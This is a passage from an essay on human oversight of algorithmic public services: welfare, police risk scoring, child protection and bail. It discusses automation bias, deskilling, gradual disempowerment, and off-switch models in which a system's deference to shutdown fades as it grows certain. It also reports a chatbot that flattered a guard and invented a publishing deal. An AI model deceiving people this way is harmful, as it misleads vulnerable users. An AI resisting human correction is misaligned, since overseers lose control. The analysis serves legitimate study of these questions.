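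The EU's AI Act, adopted after Green wrote, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, override them and stop them. It also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The power to override may not add much either, since most officials already had it formally.

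Green proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and use the algorithm only after the public has reviewed and approved the justification. This process works well for finding faults that affect many people at once, such as the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which a caseworker who sees one file at a time may never notice. It does less for someone with an unusual problem. The Arkansas woman whom a background check wrongly flagged needed the conscientious official who looked at her file. An agency therefore needs both public review and officials who check individual cases, and Green's evidence does not justify dropping the individual checks.

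People cannot check each decision by hand when AI agents take many actions without waiting for approval. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering every agent to an identified legal person and having software test each agent's actions against legal rules in real time. This would make it clearer who is responsible, but they list empirical validation among their open questions.

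### Police, child protection staff and judges

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire using the woman's account and other sources, and a formula turns the answers into a risk rating. At the lowest ratings, officers check on her discreetly from time to time, and at the highest they guard her around the clock. By January 2026 the police had made more than eight million assessments, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026), and over 100,000 cases were active.

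Officers can raise a VioGén rating that looks too low, but they seem to do so rarely. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure. Spain's interior ministry dismissed the audit because it drew on only 31 interviews, according to an elDiario.es article reprinted by the AI Incident Database. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) also notes that Eticas had limited data. The 2014 study is much older than VioGén 2, which was announced in January 2025, so officers may behave differently now.

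Officers who accept 95% of the formula's ratings aren't necessarily showing automation bias. If the formula were right 95% of the time, perfect officers would agree with it that often. But if it rates ten women in every hundred too low, officers who raise only five ratings leave at least five women with too little protection. To tell these situations apart, outsiders would need to know how often the formula is wrong. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government had not released comprehensive data on this and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm.

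In a text reposted by the AI Incident Database, Eticas says that officers raise fewer ratings when they feel overworked, although the women are in no less danger on a busy day. It is also hard for the women to object, since Eticas found that only 35% knew their rating, and the victims interviewed for the article in The Star rarely knew what part an algorithm had played in their cases.

VioGén probably counts as high-risk under the AI Act because police use it to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) explains. Fernando Miró, whose research centre is helping to update it, told El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026) that the government insists that professionals decide, never an algorithm alone. El País reports that police now open 25% to 30% of new cases on their own initiative,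 without a complaint from the woman. The ministry is also preparing new risk factors after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, according to Borraz (2026) in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*. Such a review can correct the formula for later victims, but a woman whose rating is too low today depends on the officer handling her case to correct it.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study whether officials notice wrong advice. The county introduced its family screening tool in August 2016 to help hotline staff choose which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For some time the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out the correct scores and analysed 11,802 referrals.

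The tool marks the highest-risk referrals for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop one. Staff investigated 66% of marked referrals, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often sound. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases scored too low, compared with 15% of the others.

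This is good evidence that officials can resist a wrong score, though more than half of the families with a mistaken mark still faced an investigation. What the caller said, which the score leaves out, may have justified some of those investigations. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff heard the call, could look up the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. Because the study looks back at events nobody planned, it can't show which of these factors mattered.

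American judges have taken part in randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment, which uses people's age and criminal record to score their risk of missing court or committing a crime before trial. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff showed the judge the assessment only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge released about three quarters of the arrested people without cash bail in both groups.

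Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used updated data from the same trial. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in about 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen them, and in 24.5% when the judge had. The advice had some influence, but it didn't make the judge any better at telling who would miss court or offend. Following the tool in every case would have led to worse decisions, mainly by imposing bail on more people who didn't need it.

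*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports different results from a later trial in four Utah counties, covering 9,855 cases in which the judges were harsher than the tool. By the paper's counts, when the tool favoured release, judges who couldn't see its advice imposed cash bail about 80% of the time, and judges who could see it did so about 72% of the time. These judges worked from paperwork alone, without a hearing or a defence lawyer. The raw figures don't show whether the judges or the tool were right, because nobody knows how the people who faced bail would have behaved without it. They do show that officials may often disagree with a system and still not protect anyone from it.

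Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score estimates what a person will do if the judge doesn't intervene, while the judge has to decide whether intervening would help. Bail prevents some people from offending, makes no difference to others, and may make a few people more likely to offend. Similarly, a high rating for the danger Dana faces doesn't show that moving her to another town would reduce that danger. An official who treats the rating as an instruction never considers whether the move would help.

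### A Dutch office that did not track errors

Avola is a program that turns Dutch welfare law into a series of rules and advises caseworkers on whether an applicant qualifies for benefits. Rotterdam has used it since June 2022, according to *Rights of Rotterdam residents* in the Dutch Algorithm Register, and the register's *Assess assistance application* lists it for the Leiden region from August 2025. Both entries say that an employee makes the decision. Rotterdam's entry says that the advice can be wrong only if the information is wrong, but that an employee might then refuse benefits to a person who depends on them.

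de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola in a Dutch city that they do not name. Eight people took part, from the city administration, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups. The researchers used a method from industrial safety that starts with a harm, such as a wrongful refusal, and works out which failures could combine to cause it.

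In one of their scenarios, a government database holds an out-of-date record about an applicant. Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts and advises a refusal. The caseworker trusts the advice because the program simply "implements the law", and perhaps also because disagreeing would mean writing a report for the quality assurance staff. She approves the refusal. The applicant's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody compares complaints, the developer never learns that the database is causing errors. The ombudsman can't investigate properly because the city mentions "legal tests" of the program in its documents but doesn't explain what they covered.

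This scenario is hypothetical. De Troya and colleagues did not observe anyone losing benefits this way, but they read the city's own impact assessment, which asked how the city measured the program's errors. The answer was that errors happen, but "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Nobody has the figures to disprove this claim, and if it is true, caseworkers will see so few errors that they may stop looking for them.

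### Skills and staff that are hard to replace

People may also get worse at a task once a system helps them with it. The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in about 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and about 22% afterwards.

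The study was observational, so the fall may have come from a change in the patients or the doctors' workload rather than from the AI. It also covered only a few months, too short to show whether the loss lasts or whether practice would reverse it. And spotting a growth on a screen is unlike judging a benefit claim, so caseworkers may not lose their skill at the same rate. But if experienced doctors can get worse this quickly, an office shouldn't assume that its staff could take over from the system whenever they had to.

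An office can also lose its skill when skilled staff leave. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has been using AI to reduce a backlog of 600,000 disability claims, most of which are waiting for evidence. One of its officials told Congress that a trained employee decides every claim. Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic congresswoman, replied that the department had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns*. She added that the department punishes staff for missing production targets, and that faulty tools make examiners feel like unpaid software testers.

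Budzinski is a political opponent of the administration that made the cuts, and the article doesn't show that AI caused them. But the department's inspector general found 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters that left out findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. An examiner who reads the whole file may notice such an omission. With fewer examiners and the same targets, each has less time to read the whole file, even though a person still decides every claim, as the official said.

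Staff turnover also limits how far the Allegheny findings apply to the future. The hotline staff who resisted wrong scores had learned to assess calls without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after the tool arrives will do as well, which can only be tested with newer data. In 20 years, everyone in an office might have learned the job with the system, including the supervisors who approve departures from it.

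Claimants lose alternatives when offices lose staff. A paper form is an alternative to the website only if the office has staff to process it, as New Zealand's backlog of paper replies showed.

### What control requires

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to describe these failures together. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, people can lose control to software far simpler than a superintelligence, even if no AI gains control.

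They list four requirements. People must be able to set their goals and change them later. They need a working loop in which they notice what is happening, decide what to do and act. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of an organisation must pursue goals that fit its overall goal.

A welfare office can fail on any of these even if officials still sign every decision. The Dutch city couldn't notice a pattern of errors that it didn't measure. An agency that has lost too many examiners can't correct bad decisions even when somebody notices them. American states that cut their food stamp error rate by turning away eligible people are pursuing a goal that doesn't fit the programme's purpose.

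The definition is so broad that almost every badly run office has lost control in this sense, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses are old. They also say that control comes in levels, so people can lose it over details and keep it over what matters more. Dana doesn't need to know how the office calculates her benefit as long as she and other voters can change the rules and get mistakes corrected. The more serious worry is that people lose control at the higher levels too.

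### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how that could happen without any machine seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they depend on people's work. A state needs workers who pay taxes, officials who run its offices and police who carry out its orders. All of them can refuse, so a government has reason to keep people reasonably content even between elections. As AI takes over the work, the state needs people less, and this pressure weakens. In words that Chin and colleagues quote, Kulveit and colleagues describe people who are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which is close to what Bales calls incapacitation.

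Suppose a country gradually automates its benefits, courts and policing. It starts with the welfare office, replacing the caseworkers who could have resisted an order to cut off benefits to single mothers. A minister who gives such an order now needs only the cooperation of the few dozen people who maintain the software.

Next, AI takes over most of the judges' work. A government that ignored the law used to risk resignations and hostile rulings from hundreds of judges. Now a handful of judges supervise a system that the justice ministry commissions, and the ministry chooses their replacements. Cameras, drones and prediction software then take over most police work. Officers sometimes refuse to break up a protest because they sympathise with the crowd, but a government that needs few officers has less to fear from such refusals.

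Meanwhile, companies that own AI systems pay a growing share of taxes, and wage earners pay less. A general strike that would once have emptied the treasury now barely affects it, so ministers have more reason to listen to the companies than to the strikers. Each step makes the next one easier, because the people who might have resisted it have already lost some bargaining power. This can happen without anyone intending it, since every minister involved may only have wanted shorter queues and lower costs.

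The argument is mostly theoretical, and no country has gone through the whole sequence. States that live on oil revenue give some indirect evidence. Many tax their citizens lightly and pay little attention to their demands, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on its citizens' taxes. Norway still needs its citizens to work, though, so it isn't a full test.

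Welfare is a counterexample. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many rich countries treat them generously. They vote in large numbers, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. So votes and shared interests can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. This is less reassuring for claimants like Dana, because poorer people in many countries vote less and few of their neighbours expect to need the same benefits.

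The flawless system would serve Dana even if it needed nothing from her, so the argument applies to anyone who could alter or replace the system rather than to the system itself. Those people would meet less resistance than a government does today. The danger is more immediate under the faulty system, because the ministry has its own interests and already controls the software.

### When dependence does no harm

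People depend on many systems they don't understand, such as water treatment and lifts, and most of this dependence is harmless. Failures in a benefit system are harder to notice and may be harder to repair. A whole street notices within hours when the taps run dry, and the water company's managers may live there. But when a system wrongly refuses a benefit, only the claimant knows about the refusal, and she may think it is correct. Many engineers can repair a water pump, while perhaps only one supplier can repair the benefit software.

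Voters can reverse a bad decision to automate, and governments have sometimes done so under public pressure. Amsterdam abandoned its fraud model after a pilot, and caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to investigate. The city could do that because it still employed them. After ten years of automation, it would have had to recruit and train new caseworkers while claims piled up.

AI can also give people more power over institutions. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Most felt AI had made them more capable. A father in Singapore used it to learn about support services for his autistic son, and said he could now judge whether clinicians were worth listening to and no longer felt out of control. People with the least stable lives reported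 the largest gains, which is encouraging for someone in Dana's position.

The study measured how people felt and did not test what they had achieved. It recruited only daily users, so it left out people who had tried chatbots and given up. Four of the nine researchers work at Google, which makes a chatbot. Participants reported fewer gains in dealing with institutions than in other parts of life, and some worried that they were becoming less able to think for themselves. Many kept using AI after it made serious mistakes. One woman kept using a chatbot even though it never delivered a presentation it had promised, and she had to write it herself the night before meeting investors.

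A chatbot can help Dana write a better appeal, but that won't help her much if the official who reads it has no time to think about it or no power to change the result. Good appeals might make matters worse for a while if thousands of people send them to an office that has cut its staff. The benefits of AI for claimants therefore depend partly on keeping enough capable people in the offices that decide appeals.

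An office could test which kind of dependence it has. Allegheny County's software fault was an accidental test of this kind, and the Polish study resembles another.

| Test | Sign of harmless dependence | Sign of harmful dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors insert wrong advice into old cases and ask staff to review them | Staff reject wrong advice far more often than right advice | Staff approve both about equally often |
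| Staff decide a sample of cases each year without the system | Their accuracy stays the same | Their accuracy falls, or too few staff remain to run the test |
| The office practises working without the system for a week | Rent money and urgent protection still arrive | Payments stop |
| An outsider follows complaints through the office | Someone compares them and corrects the rules | Each complaint goes back to the official who approved the decision |
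| Claimants campaign for changes that would cost the government money | They sometimes succeed | They succeed only when the change saves money |

The first four tests are fairly inexpensive, and using old cases avoids harming anyone. The last test is harder to interpret because claimants lost many such campaigns before AI, and a government may refuse for good reasons. It would be a clearer warning if claimants succeeded less and less often as the state needed fewer caseworkers, judges and police. But by the time that trend was obvious, claimants might have too little influence to reverse it.

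## When such a system would need or respect human choice

A state that no longer needed its citizens' work would still have a reason to keep them involved if the system running its services needed their choices. A system needs a person's choice when it would do its job worse without it, or could not do the job at all. It respects her choice when it leaves the decision to her even though it could do just as well alone. Either can lead to deference, in which the system leaves her a decision it could make itself. But a need that comes from the system's ignorance disappears as the system learns, and she then has to rely on its respect or on something that makes it ask her.

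### What a system can learn by asking

The simplest reason to ask Dana is that she knows things the system doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a mathematical model to study when a machine would let people switch it off. Its reasoning about when asking helps applies to any decision a system could leave to someone else. In the model, a robot aims only to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose the act and let her allow or stop it. Doing nothing is worth 0 to her, and the act is worth *U*, which may be negative.

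Suppose the act is moving Dana to the other town, and *U* is how much better that would be for her than staying. The system's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Moving her at once is therefore worth 1 on average, but there is a 31% chance that it would make her worse off. If Dana never makes a mistake, she will agree when *U* is positive and refuse when it is negative. With mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, leaving the choice to her is worth

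E[max(*U*, 0)] = *μ*Φ(*μ*/*σ*) + *σφ*(*μ*/*σ*) ≈ 1.396

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. Asking her gains about 0.4.

Now suppose that Dana chooses wrongly with probability *e*, however much is at stake. She then sometimes refuses a good move or accepts a bad one, and leaving the choice to her is worth

(1 − *e*) × 1.396 − *e* × 0.396

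This is more than 1 only if *e* is below about 22%. The case for asking becomes much weaker once the system has studied Dana for longer and its standard deviation has fallen to 0.5:

| | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that moving is worse for Dana | 31% | 2.3% |
| Value of moving her at once | 1 | 1 |
| Value of leaving it to someone who never errs | 1.396 | 1.004 |
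| Gain from asking | 0.396 | 0.004 |
| Error rate above which asking does not pay | 22% | 0.4% |

In the second case, asking is worthwhile only if Dana would choose correctly more than 99.5% of the time, which is a lot to expect of anyone, frightened or not.

The flat error rate simplifies the sum but slightly understates the value of asking Dana. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and a person who does so can err more often before asking stops being worthwhile. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and showed that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. Neither change preserves the need for her choice in the long run, because when the robot is certain what the act is worth, deferring is as good as acting only if the person never errs.

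Designers can't solve this by making the system less certain than its evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot helped people most when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that help more when the robot had more acts to choose from. They also point out that the robot in their model gets information only from the person's decision. A real system might read Dana's messages instead of asking her.

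Dana might still know a fact the system doesn't, such as that her former partner has found a job abroad. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a system has no incentive to defer to a person if it observes everything that person observes. The flawless system makes no factual errors, so it would have little to learn from Dana unless she told it something new.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. The car's task is clear, and the child is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. In their model, the more a system learns about adults, the less reason it has to treat them differently from the toddler. Any argument for treating them differently must therefore rest on something other than information.

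### Consent and promises

One reason an AI system would need or respect human choice is that some choices change what other people may do. For example, a plumber who lets himself into Dana's home without asking is an intruder, even if she was just about to invite him, because she hasn't yet given him permission to enter.

Promises also change the facts. In *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, Elson gives the example of someone who promises to hand over £10 and so acquires a reason to do it. Suppose the system knows that on Sunday Dana will promise to look after her sister's children in August. If it tells her sister on Saturday, she can make plans, but until Dana promises, her sister has no right to complain if Dana books a holiday instead.

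If a system needed Dana's permission, or needed her to have obligations to someone, she would therefore have to do something, because knowing what she would do is not enough.

### Choices with no best answer

A person, rather than the system, may also need to choose between very different goods. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Philosophers often call such options incommensurable.

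Dana's choice may be like this. Moving would make her safer, while staying would keep her near her sister and her job. Suppose neither seems better to her, and the system then finds a flat in the other town with a bigger kitchen. The kitchen makes moving a little more attractive but probably doesn't settle the matter, so the options were not equal to begin with.

Raz argued that reason often rules out the bad options and leaves several acceptable ones, and the person then simply chooses. The philosopher Ruth Chang goes further in *Hard Choices* (2017). She says that such options are "on a par", meaning they are comparable and roughly as good as each other overall, but good in very different ways. A person can commit to one by putting herself behind some feature of it, such as the intellectual excitement of a career in philosophy. Chang thinks this gives the person a new reason and can make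 that option the right one for her. Someone else with the same facts could commit to the other option, and neither would be mistaken. People can also drift, by taking the easiest option or the one that pleases their parents. Chang considers drifting rational too, but a drifter hasn't made the option her own in the same way.

According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang used love to illustrate this. Someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person for her to spend her life with, though before he was only on a par with Tom and Dick. Chang does not think machines can do this.

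If she is right, the flawless system could know everything about both towns and still not find a better option, because neither would be better until Dana committed to one. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang therefore proposes that designers build machines to recognise hard choices and bring people in to make them. She doesn't think the machine may settle these choices by tossing a coin, though it could if the options were impossible to compare. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she said that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts people's values, and that fixing this would be expensive but possible.

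Most systems that pursue several goals at once would struggle to recognise a hard choice. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes two usual methods. One gives each goal a weight and adds up the scores, so it always produces a winner or a tie. The other lists every option that no alternative beats on all counts. That list would include both of Dana's options, but it might also include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because only the second option provides cake. This method therefore can't separate hard choices from obvious ones. Wang thinks designers may be able to solve this problem. Building a system that could resolve a hard choice would be harder, because the system would have to change its own objectives instead of picking arbitrarily.

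The second limitation matters little to Dana, because she can resolve the choice herself, but the first could harm her. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently on different days. She then looks irrational to a system that learns from her choices. If Dana says on Monday that she will stay and on Thursday that she will go, the system may raise its estimate of her error rate and stop asking her. A better system would let her answer that she can't rank the two.

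Some philosophers deny that such options exist. Perhaps one of Dana's options is better and nobody knows which, in which case the flawless system could tell her. Or perhaps "better" is vague, like "bald", and no further facts would settle a borderline case. Elson prefers the second view and thinks it has few consequences for human agency. Chang argues partly from the fact that people sensibly keep thinking after they find that neither option is better. Elson replies that people also do this when one option is best. He kept comparing travel insurance policies after finding the right one because he wanted to be sure. He also finds it much clearer that a person can create a reason by promising than just by willing it.

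Dana still has a claim to decide if Chang is wrong and "better" is vague, because there is still no definite best option for the system to find, and somebody has to choose. According to Tasioulas, one reason for a human to choose is that people express and develop their tastes and characters by choosing between acceptable options. That reason applies strongly to where Dana lives but hardly at all to which day her benefit arrives.

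### Whether perfect prediction could replace a choice

Suppose the flawless system can predict every choice Dana will make. It no longer needs her choices as information, but this doesn't make them unreal or worthless. Her friends can predict that she will fetch her son from school if he falls ill, but she still makes that decision herself.

Predicting that someone would consent is not the same as getting their consent, and the difference matters more when they could have been asked. Dana's predicted wishes can excuse a surgeon for acting without her permission if she is unconscious after an attack, but they don't excuse a system that could have asked her but skipped this to save time.

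Commitment is a stranger case. The system might know on Monday that Dana will commit on Friday to staying near her sister. On Chang's view, the reason that will make staying better for her doesn't exist until she commits. If the system turns down the flat in the other town on Monday, Dana gets what she would have chosen without choosing it. She could still commit to her home afterwards, as people do to towns where their parents happened to settle, but she would have lost the alternative before deciding against it.

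The most ambitious plan for acting on predicted wishes is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI should act only where these wishes agree. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew this, he would ask for box B.

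Fred's case is easy because he would agree as soon as somebody told him. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an improved wish to the actual person. The distance is tiny for Fred, but it might be enormous for a wish that Dana would form only after a thousand years of reflection. Yudkowsky also recognised that improved wishes may be unpredictable or contradict one another, as they might in a hard choice.

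The main objection is that a person hasn't authorised a decision just because a system predicts that they would. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to John Rawls's theory of justice, which asks what principles people would agree to under fair conditions. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If Dana would have signed, that may show that the terms were good for her, but it doesn't bind her to them or give anyone else the right to enforce them.

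A defender of Yudkowsky's plan could reply that he was trying to give an AI decent aims, not to consent on people's behalf. Our wiser selves might also want the AI to let us run our own lives, and then the plan would protect actual choices. But those choices would depend on the result of a calculation, and people could lose them if the calculation were slightly different. It would be safer to treat the extrapolation as a proposal and let actual people vote on it. They would probably agree, once they had heard the explanation, if the proposal was close to what they already wanted. If it was far from that, they might refuse something that really was good for them, and requiring their authorisation means accepting that risk.

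### Respect as one of the system's aims

If the system doesn't need Dana's choices, its designers could still make it respect them, for example by giving her agency a weight alongside her safety. Suppose a serious attack would reduce Dana's well-being by 100 units, and deciding for herself where to live is worth 5. If moving would cut the risk of an attack from 4% to 1%, it would prevent an average loss of 3 units, so the system would let her decide. If the risk of an attack where she lives now rose to 10%, moving would prevent an average loss of 9 units, and the system would move her.

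Under this design, the system respects her choice only while the danger is small. A weight of 50 would protect her in nearly every case, but the designers could not determine by measurement whether 5 or 50 is correct. By choosing a weight, they would be deciding how much danger people may accept.

A system that tried to maximise Dana's free choices over her lifetime would protect her no better, because it might move her by force now so that she could make more free choices later.

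Designers could instead treat her will as settling the matter, as Groll would, and make some of her decisions off limits to the system. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, shows how this could work in economic theory. Under the First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics, competition produces an efficient result if certain conditions hold, including a market for everything that matters. A result is efficient if nobody could become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. The theorem assumes that people make their own choices and that nobody tampers with their preferences. Perrier proves a version for an economy in which AI systems choose for people. In this version, every aspect of autonomy that affects people's welfare must either have a price or be fixed in advance by law or other institutions.

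If Dana's right to decide where she lives were tradable, she could give it up for a better flat, but if institutions protected it, no plan would be allowed to take it away, even one that made her much safer.

Perrier also examines what happens when an AI agent's aims differ slightly from those of the person it serves. Suppose a system picks a flat for Dana, and it scores each flat she can afford within 5 points of what the flat is worth to her. At worst, it scores the best flat 5 points too low and another 5 points too high, so she gets a flat that is worth 10 points less to her. In general, her loss can't exceed twice the system's largest error. This is reassuring if the errors are small, but it assumes that her preferences don't change.

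A system that can change what people want is more dangerous. In Perrier's example, a company sells a cheap service while its AI shapes its customers' attention and tastes. The prices leave out the harm the company does by changing what people want. The market may still look healthy, since people are buying what they want at low prices. In Dana's case, a system that had to respect her decision could spend six months making her dislike her town and then do as she asked. A rule against overriding her would do little to protect her unless the system were also forbidden to change her preferences in this way. Perrier's theorem doesn't show how often real economies meet its conditions, and an efficient result could still leave Dana poor.

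The system also cannot treat every human decision as off limits. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes deference as leaving certain decisions to people, as doctors do with patients, possibly even when the system rates another choice as better. It also warns that a system running a city's electricity grid might let one person shut the grid down and cause many deaths. Mill and Feinberg distinguished risking one's own life, as the patient does, from risking other people's, as the person shutting down the grid does. Dana's decision to stay falls somewhere in between because of her son.

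Any such rule has exceptions, and somebody has to apply them. If the system itself decides whether Dana is competent, whether the danger to her son is serious and whether the matter is an emergency, it can always find a way to overrule her. Even if it never abuses this power, she would be relying on its character, which is Sparrow's complaint about a friendly master, and its owner could still change the rule overnight. Built-in respect for human choice is worth having because it works even when no court is open, but the system's decisions also need an outside check.

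### Checks outside the system

Five external safeguards would help protect people's choices, although all of them can formally exist and still do very little: reasons people can use, an appeal to someone able to change the result, a real alternative, the possibility of going back, and people who can still run the service.

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person opts when she faces a life-changing decision and makes it her own. She converts when something pushes her into a new outlook before she can test it. She drifts when small steps commit her to a path without her noticing. Ji argues that AI systems can turn opting into converting or drifting. People still seem to be choosing freely when they accept a recommendation, follow a ranking or fail to appeal.

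One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems between 12-hour shifts. A chatbot praised them, promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist. He later took more than 500 printed pages of the conversation to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou. No one forced him, but he spent months pursuing a future the chatbot had made up. The case is extreme, and Ji makes an argument without measuring how often such things happen. The article's most useful point for Dana is that the same recommendation has more influence on someone with few people to ask and little room for mistakes.

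**Reasons people can use.** Good reasons answer the objection that people can't follow the decisions that govern them. Tasioulas asks whether an algorithm can give a defendant reasons he could recognise as grounds for sending him to prison, which a list of statistical factors may not do. In a benefits case, the letter should tell Dana that the office counted £900 of back wages as June's income, and that a payslip showing when she earned it would restore her payment. Writing such letters takes staff time, and decisions may be less accurate if the office has to use simpler rules that it can explain. The explanation becomes a formality if the letter leaves out the factor that decided the case. Ji adds a subtler failure, in which the office tells people how to meet a target but never lets them question it. Dana might learn how to qualify as a "high-risk victim" without being able to object that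 the definition ignores threats made to her sister.

**An appeal to someone who can change the result** protects Dana against errors and unchecked power. It takes time and money, and human review can add errors, as Huq warned, so an appeal on the facts might require new evidence, while an appeal on questions of value would not. An appeal is a formality if the reviewer sees only the system's summary, or if Dana loses the flat while she waits. Continuing to pay her benefit until the reviewer decides would help her more than a longer form for stating her case. The office would lose some money on hopeless appeals, but it could limit the loss by deciding them quickly.

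**A real alternative.** People can't consent to a system they can't refuse. An alternative also weakens the power of whoever runs the system, because people can leave if they are treated badly. But it means paying for two services, one of which may have few users and high expenses. Some functions can't be optional. Dana's former partner, for example, can't be free to opt out of the police. A choice becomes a formality if the human service takes three months longer or if its staff quietly use the same score. Ji observes that people can have plenty of options and still lack a meaningful choice. An authority should therefore check whether people who refuse the system end up worse off for refusing it.

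**The possibility of going back.** Being able to reverse a decision addresses the worry that it will bind people who later change their minds, or bind their children. The law may allow Dana to come home after a move, but by then another family may have her flat and another worker her job. Ji proposes "counterfactual reparation", which means keeping lost alternatives open where possible and helping people return to them. This includes recording what a recommendation assumed and offering second chances and practical support. But keeping a flat empty for six months at £900 a month costs £5,400, and another family could have lived there. Reversibility can't be the only consideration either, because Dana could be killed if she stays, and that would be irreversible. Still, it is another reason to try guarding her flat before moving her.

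The public can end a system's rule only if people can still run the service without it, and an office can't offer appeals or alternatives without trained staff. Those staff must be paid, and they need practice. If they practise on live cases, some claimants will get worse decisions than the system would have given them. When this safeguard becomes a formality, it is usually because the office has kept the job titles but the people in them do only what the system suggests.

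With the faulty system, these arrangements mainly catch mistakes. They give people control over the flawless system in exchange for slightly worse or more expensive results. The people who bear those losses should decide how much control is worth them.

### Dana's three decisions

The system needs very little from Dana to work out her benefit. It needs her wages and the names of the people living in the flat, and once it can get these from official records, her answers add nothing. It has no hard choices to make, because it applies rates set by Parliament. Her consent matters only to whether the state may combine her records. Some people would rather fill in a form, and the office should let them. Dana also needs a letter she can follow, and an appeal that keeps the rent paid while somebody looks at her payslips. Leaving her to calculate her own benefit would give her more work without showing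 her any respect.

The dispute with the landlord is different because his interests count too. Who caused the mould is a question of fact, and the flawless system can find the leaking gutter without Dana. But it needs her to say what she wants done about it. If she hasn't decided, there may be no answer for the system to find. A settlement would need her agreement and the landlord's, and predicting that they would both sign is no substitute. So the system should tell both of them what it has found and wait. If Dana asks for a ruling, she can have one on Friday. If she would rather talk to the other tenants first, the system should let her, even though her son will have to sleep in the living room for longer.

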